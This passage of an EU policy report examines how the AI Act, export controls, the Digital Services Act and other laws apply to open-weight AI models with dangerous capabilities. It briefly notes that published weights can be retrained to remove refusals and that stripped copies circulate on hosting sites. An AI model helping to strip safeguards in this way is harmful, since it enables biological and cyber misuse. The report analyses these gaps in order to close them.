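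Article 5(3) is therefore vulnerable to legal challenge, though an individual order under it might survive. The Commission could argue that the order only anticipates an Article 93 restriction and that Article 5(3) describes how to make one quickly. The wording of Article 5(3) supports this argument, because its grounds of urgency closely follow those in the market surveillance rules that let an authority act before hearing a company.

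Uuk wanted the power to cover models already on the market and to continue after proceedings open. The second extension would have a firmer basis in Article 101(6), which is about proceedings. The Commission kept the power but did not extend it.

A developer could challenge an order in court and ask for its suspension while the case continues. With a closed model, a mistaken suspension does limited damage, because the developer can withdraw the model again. If a court suspended an order against an open release for even one day, the developer could publish the weights, and no later judgment could undo the publication. The Commission would be safer using an urgent request under Article 93, which the Act does provide for, and keeping Article 5(3) in reserve.

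Other consultation comments had some effect. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The final text gives them 21 days, though CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. The final text also requires outside experts to declare their interests, as Uuk had recommended.

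### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus gave the AI Office much stronger powers, but over AI systems. It did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules, the open-source exemption and the safety duties. The Office now has two unequal sets of powers:

| Power | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Entering business premises in the EU | Yes | No |
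| Ordering a company to keep data and documents | Yes | No express power |
| Fining a company for breaking binding commitments | Yes | Not listed in Article 101 |
| Daily penalties for disobedience | Yes, with a ceiling | Mentioned, but without grounds or a ceiling |
| Publishing decisions with the company's name | Required | No equivalent rule |

The ceiling for daily penalties seems to be 5% of average daily turnover, although the wording is awkward. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is:

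€2 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €274,000 a day

Uuk had asked the Commission to use the implementing regulation to set the grounds and ceiling for daily penalties relating to models. The Commission did not, and it probably could not have done so lawfully, because the size of such penalties is for the legislature to decide, as Parliament and the Council did for systems.

The new powers may still help indirectly. If Moonshot runs its own chatbot on Kimi K3, the AI Office supervises that chatbot and could inspect any premises the company has in the EU. The Omnibus allows inspectors' findings to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include supervising models. But the Office must state the subject of an inspection in advance, and a court would probably object if the Office inspected a chatbot only to collect evidence about the model.

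The European Parliament and the Council also reworded a rule that mentions open-source releases. Under Article 25(4), the supplier of a component used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The rule is meant to help products such as recruitment software comply with the Act and does not address weapons. It is unclear how developers could make such agreements with companies that download their models without telling them.

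The part of the Omnibus most relevant to dual-use risks bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied under the Act since 2 December 2026 and covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly do it without "significant technical modification", unless they have reasonable safeguards. A recital says that corrective measures should take account of how the provider distributes the system, and gives open-source release as an example.

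This safeguard duty applies whatever the system's training compute or licence. The legislature could write a similar rule for help with biological weapons, and the intimate-image ban shows that it is willing to act quickly when a harm is visible. But a rule with the same wording would miss the most worrying case, in which a developer publishes only a model's weights and someone else retrains the model to remove its refusals. The ban applies to systems, not to weights alone, and the retraining is arguably a significant technical modification, in which case the original developer would not be responsible.

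### What needs Parliament and the Council

The Commission has a partial substitute for most of the changes that need an amendment:

| Change | Provision to amend | What the Commission can do without an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for models below the upper tier | Article 55, or the definitions in Article 3 | Designate individual models or change the thresholds |
| Removing the open-source exemption | Articles 53(2) and 54(6) | Request information from the provider |
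| Duties for sites that host models | A new article | Ask hosts to cooperate |
| Higher fines or daily penalties | Article 101 | Impose fines up to the present ceiling |
| Interim measures with a secure legal basis | Article 93 or 101 | Make an urgent request under Article 93 |
| Commission approval before release | Article 55 and a new procedure | Set a deadline for test results through common rules |

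Safety duties below the upper tier would make the most difference. Parliament and the Council could require anyone who publishes a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP to first test fine-tuned copies for biological and cyber risks. This rule would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also many harmless models whose developers would have to pay for the tests. Parliament and the Council could instead amend Article 3(64) so that high-impact capabilities include a fixed level of dangerous skill, whatever the best models can do. This seems better because fewer developers would have new duties, and a dangerous model would not leave the upper tier merely because others had improved.

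Removing the exemption would achieve much less, because it would add documentation duties but no safety duties. A narrower amendment could keep the exemption but require providers of large open models to record their training compute and name a contact in the EU. This would give the AI Office the two things it most needs from those providers without imposing the rest of the paperwork on small developers.

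Recalls currently bind only the provider, and duties for hosts would fill that gap. The Commission could send hosting sites a list of recalled files to delete. Sites usually recognise a file by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, so hosts would also have to look for altered copies. If they faced fines for missing one, they might delete legitimate models as a precaution, including copies that safety researchers use. These duties would have the most effect in the first days after a model's release and on large sites with business in Europe.

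Higher fines are the least promising of these changes. The Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, compared with 3% or €15 million for model providers. Raising the limit for model providers would put more pressure on companies with European income, but a developer with no assets in the EU can ignore either amount. Daily penalties would be more useful against a company that refuses to hand over its test results, because the amount owed would grow with each day of delay.

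### The reviews under Article 112

The Act sets dates for reconsidering these choices. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and whether it needs more resources. It must report the result to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must carry out a general review of the Act a year later and every four years after that, and propose amendments if necessary. It must also consider every year whether to change the list of prohibited practices.

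The Commission can propose an amendment before any of these dates. It proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, before the 2028 review, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, a little over seven months later. The original Act took about three years. If the Commission waited until August 2028 to propose new duties for open models, those duties could become law in spring 2029 at the Omnibus's pace, or in 2031 at the original Act's. Companies would then normally get more time to comply.

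## Export controls and other EU law on dual-use technology

An amendment to the AI Act is less urgent where another EU law already covers what it misses. The AI Office does not enforce any of the ones that come closest:

| Law or plan | What it could affect | Who enforces it | Role of the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Use Regulation | Sending weights out of the EU | National licensing authorities | None |
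| Digital Services Act | Sites that host weights | The Commission for the largest platforms, national authorities for the rest | No formal role |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The software that attackers target | National market surveillance authorities | None over models |
| Biotech Act (proposal) | Orders for synthetic DNA | National authorities | None in the biosecurity rules |
| Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI | Testing, and access to closed models | Nobody, because it is not binding | It would use the results of a new testing centre |

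### When an export needs a licence

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, covers dual-use items in the trade-law sense. Its definition of "export" includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. A developer in Paris that posts model weights for public download is therefore exporting them if weights count as software or technology. Annex I, the regulation's control list, defines software as programs, and technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Weights are numbers that a program loads, so they fit neither definition neatly, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

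An exporter needs a licence in any of these cases:

- Annex I lists the item.
- The national authority has told the exporter that an unlisted item is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that could carry them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo (Article 4).
- The authority has told the exporter that unlisted surveillance technology may serve repression or serious human rights violations (Article 5).
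- A member state has put the item on a national list for reasons of public security or human rights (Article 9).

An exporter who knows of a weapons use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. According to a European Commission notice (2026), the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia go further and require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. The surveillance rule has no accompanying list, although the Commission originally proposed one, as Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* points out. The rule covers products specially designed to spy on people, so a general-purpose model would normally fall outside it.

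The regulation also covers technical assistance, meaning support with repair, development, manufacture, testing or maintenance. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains that this includes help given from within the EU and help that EU residents give abroad. Help with a listed item needs a licence once the authority has warned the provider of one of the uses in Article 4, according to Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force*. If an engineer in Berlin advised a foreign laboratory on growing a listed pathogen, the German authority could require a licence by giving such a warning. It is less clear whether a company gives technical assistance when a model on its servers answers the laboratory's questions. The developer gives little if any assistance once the laboratory has downloaded the weights and runs the model itself.

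These controls apply only to exports from the EU and related assistance. When Moonshot uploads weights from China, nothing leaves the EU, so even a perfect control list would mostly bind Mistral and other European developers.

### Whether the control list covers model weights

In 2026, Annex I to the EU Dual-Use Regulation does not appear to list AI model weights. A new version of the annex took effect on 20 November. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes additions that mainly concern chips for data centres and equipment for making semiconductors. Neither that article nor Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) mentions AI models, and the previous list had no entry for weights.

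The chip entries are the ones most directly related to AI. The list already covered chips with a Total Processing Performance (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000. It now also covers data-centre chips rated from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92:

performance density = Total Processing Performance ÷ die area in square millimetres

A chip rated 4,000 with 600 square millimetres of the relevant circuitry has a density of 6.7, so its exporter needs a licence. If the circuitry covers 800 square millimetres, the density is 5.0 and the new entry does not apply. These controls may make it harder for a foreign developer to train its next model, but they do not restrict the weights it publishes.

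Some older entries are closer to what a dangerous model can do. Annex I controls software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines intrusion software as software that is designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that takes or changes data or makes the device run instructions from outside. GLM-5.3 can write such software, but Z.ai would say it did not specially design the model to do so. The entry fits better if someone has deliberately trained a model for hacking, as OpenAI did with the version of gpt-oss that it tested and never released.

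Annex I also controls the technology required to produce listed pathogens. A model that could guide someone through producing one from start to finish arguably contains that technology. Its developer would answer that the model learned everything from public texts, which Annex I does not control.

In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to its export control list, but left out published weights. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

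### Who could add model weights

The Commission updates Annex I by delegated act, and Parliament and the Council have two months to object, or four if either extends the period. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven delegated acts between September 2021 and December 2025. Six updated Annex I, and one removed Russia from a simplified licensing scheme.

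The Commission has less freedom to amend the EU's dual-use control list than to change the AI Act's compute threshold. It can only add items that the member states have committed to control, under a treaty or through one of four international export control regimes. Software usually comes under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus and includes Russia. National Law Review cites reports that Russia blocked controls on emerging technologies there. Since 2025 the member states have avoided this obstacle by committing to control further items outside the consensus decisions, and the Commission then adds those items to the list as EU-only entries.

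This can be quick. The member states notified their latest commitments on 15 April 2026, and the new list took effect just over seven months later. But the governments had to agree first, and France, where Mistral is based, would have little reason to accept a licence requirement that did not apply to Moonshot.

A member state could restrict exports of model weights on its own by adding them to its national control list. The Commission publishes a compilation of these lists, and other member states can then require a licence for the same items (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether any national list includes model weights.

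The EU could also amend the regulation itself. The Commission is evaluating it and took comments from 23 July to 15 October 2026, according to its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*.

### Published weights and the public domain

Even if the EU listed model weights, most published weights would remain uncontrolled, because Annex I exempts software and technology "in the public domain". The European Commission defines this as software or technology "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and adds that copyright restrictions do not remove it from the public domain.

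Weights under Apache 2.0 clearly meet this definition, since anyone may pass them on. Kimi K3's weights probably do too, because the licence restricts some companies' commercial use more than it restricts sharing. Weights under a research-only licence are harder to classify, because the ban on redistribution might count as only a copyright restriction, like the notice in a published book. Weights are not in the public domain if the developer gives them only to approved users who promise not to share them.

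The exception makes sense for a textbook, because requiring a licence cannot make published information secret again. It works awkwardly for model weights, because a developer that shares a dangerous model with ten vetted laboratories abroad could need a licence, while one that has already released the model publicly could keep distributing it without one.

However, the exception may not cover the controls on unlisted items. The note that exempts public-domain software refers only to the categories of "this list" (the note on technology is worded more broadly), while Article 4 is about items that are not on the list. A national authority could therefore try to warn a developer under Article 4 even about a public model, but it would have to link the export to a weapons use, which is hard when the recipients are anonymous.

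### The moment before publication

Weights that a developer has not yet released are not in the public domain. The developer could argue that the public-domain exception should still cover their publication, because publishing them makes them public. An authority could reply that the developer would first be exporting weights that are still private, which requires a licence if they are controlled.

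A Dutch dispute over bird flu research raised the question of whether a scientist needed an export licence to publish under the previous dual-use regulation. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get a licence before he sent an American journal a paper on making the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and got the licence. In 2013 a district court agreed with the government that he had needed one. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question.

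The government's reading seems better, since otherwise anyone could avoid the controls by publishing to everyone at once. If it is right, a licence requirement could make a developer get permission before it releases weights, which the AI Act does not do. At present only Article 4 or a national list could impose that requirement on an ordinary general-purpose model. Article 4 also depends on the national licensing authority knowing about the model in time, and providers send their compute notices to the Commission instead.

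### Why an export control does not stop release inside the EU

Publishing weights only to people in the EU is not an export. The regulation restricts transfers between member states for the most sensitive items, listed in Annex IV, but that annex is a short selection from Annex I and does not include model weights. A developer that couldn't get an export licence could still let everyone in the EU download the model, as long as it blocked visitors from outside the EU. Someone in the EU who wanted to attack a local hospital could then lawfully download the latest version and use it in the attack.

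An order under Article 93 of the AI Act can stop a provider from supplying a model only within the EU, while refusing an export licence stops supply only outside it. If the Commission and the national authority acted at the same time, they could prevent a European developer from publishing the model at all. Either measure alone would soon become ineffective, because one person in a place where supply was still allowed could copy the model to a public site. That person might also be breaking export law, but an authority would have to find them before it could enforce that law.

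### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies, and the article does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion in Article 2(3) narrow. The Act still covers a civilian model that an army would find useful, and Recital 24 confirms that it covers systems with both military and civilian purposes. Article 2(3) also refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models. A developer that lets everyone download its weights could hardly claim to supply them exclusively for defence. If Mistral published a systemic-risk model that was very good at finding flaws in weapons software, it would still have to assess and reduce the risks under Article 55.

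If the French defence ministry downloaded the model's weights, trained the model for cyberattacks and used the result only for that, the AI Act would not cover its system and the AI Office could not inspect it. If a contractor later sold the system to a bank for security testing, the Act would apply to that use.

Leaks are the more serious risk for open weights. In 2017 criminals and state hackers reused an attack tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, including in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A military hacking model could leak in the same way. It would then be an open-weight model that its developer had never placed on the market, so the Commission would have no provider to order to act.

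### Sites that host weights

Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act imposes duties on sites that host other people's models. These duties mainly concern illegal content, which is information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or through a related activity. Sites must let people report illegal content. They are not liable for what users upload until they know it is illegal, and they keep that protection only if they then quickly remove it or block access to it. Governments cannot require them to check everything users store.

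Dangerous models are usually legal. EU law requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed primarily for cybercrime, intending that someone use them to commit a crime. This could cover a model trained for fraud and advertised to criminals, but it would not cover Kimi K3, or a copy with its refusals removed that a researcher uploaded for study.

After a recall, the Commission or anyone else could report the remaining copies to the sites hosting them and argue that supplying these copies in the EU is now unlawful. Many sites would probably delete them. But a recall order binds only the provider, so a copy uploaded by someone else doesn't clearly break it, and a site that refused to delete it would have a reasonable defence.

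Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including effects on public security. The Commission supervises this and can fine platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. By the end of 2025, it had not designated any site for sharing AI models as such a platform. If it did, it could ask how the site deals with models stripped of their safeguards, which would come closer to closing the AI Act's gap on hosting than any other measure now in force.

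### Securing software and DNA orders

Other laws reduce the harm that someone can do with a model, whichever model they use. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to design them securely and fix flaws throughout the support period. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and the rest of the law will apply from December 2027.

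The Cyber Resilience Act does little about open models themselves. Its security requirements cover a product's own vulnerability to attack, not its usefulness for attacking other products. The Act exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and under the recitals, software generally isn't commercial if its maker earns nothing from it. Meta's Muse Glimmer might therefore be exempt even if its weights count as software. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties, and authorities cannot fine them for breaches.

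The Cyber Resilience Act is more useful for protecting the targets of attacks. It will require the manufacturers it covers to distribute security updates without delay, which leaves attackers less time to exploit a published fix, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act whose biosecurity rules would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate need. It is unconfirmed whether Parliament and the Council have agreed on the final text.

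These rules would not restrict any model's weights, but they may do more against biological misuse than a rule on weights could. Someone who needs a custom-made piece of a virus has to buy it or make it, whether the instructions came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. According to National Law Review, the export control list has also become stricter and now covers automatic synthesizers that build DNA or RNA chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. Screening does not help against chemical weapons or natural samples of a pathogen, and software can miss a dangerous sequence that someone has rewritten to look harmless.

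### The Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) states the problem with open models more directly than any of these laws. The Commission expects the most advanced capabilities to become increasingly available to criminals as open models catch up. But the plan creates no duties, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, describes it as mostly recommendations.

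The AI Office would benefit most from the EU evaluation centre planned for 2027. The centre would test models and providers' precautions and give early warnings, including about biological risks, but it would not certify that a model complies with the AI Act. The European Commission also plans to set criteria for the outside evaluators that the Code of Practice requires. Both measures could improve the testing of an open model before release, if its developer agrees to take part. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building a separate platform for trying out AI in cyber defence, which the Commission states is not meant for checking compliance.

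In its summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission encourages organisations to use open models, where appropriate, to find and fix flaws faster. It does not propose restricting these models.

The Commission and ENISA are to write a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how developers of closed models should choose which European organisations get early access. Uuk reports that the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on the plan on 16 November, but whether the Blueprint has appeared is unconfirmed. Developers would not have to follow it. Its value also depends on how quickly organisations get access, because a hospital that waited as long as ENISA did for Mythos 5 could get access after attackers had a comparable open model.
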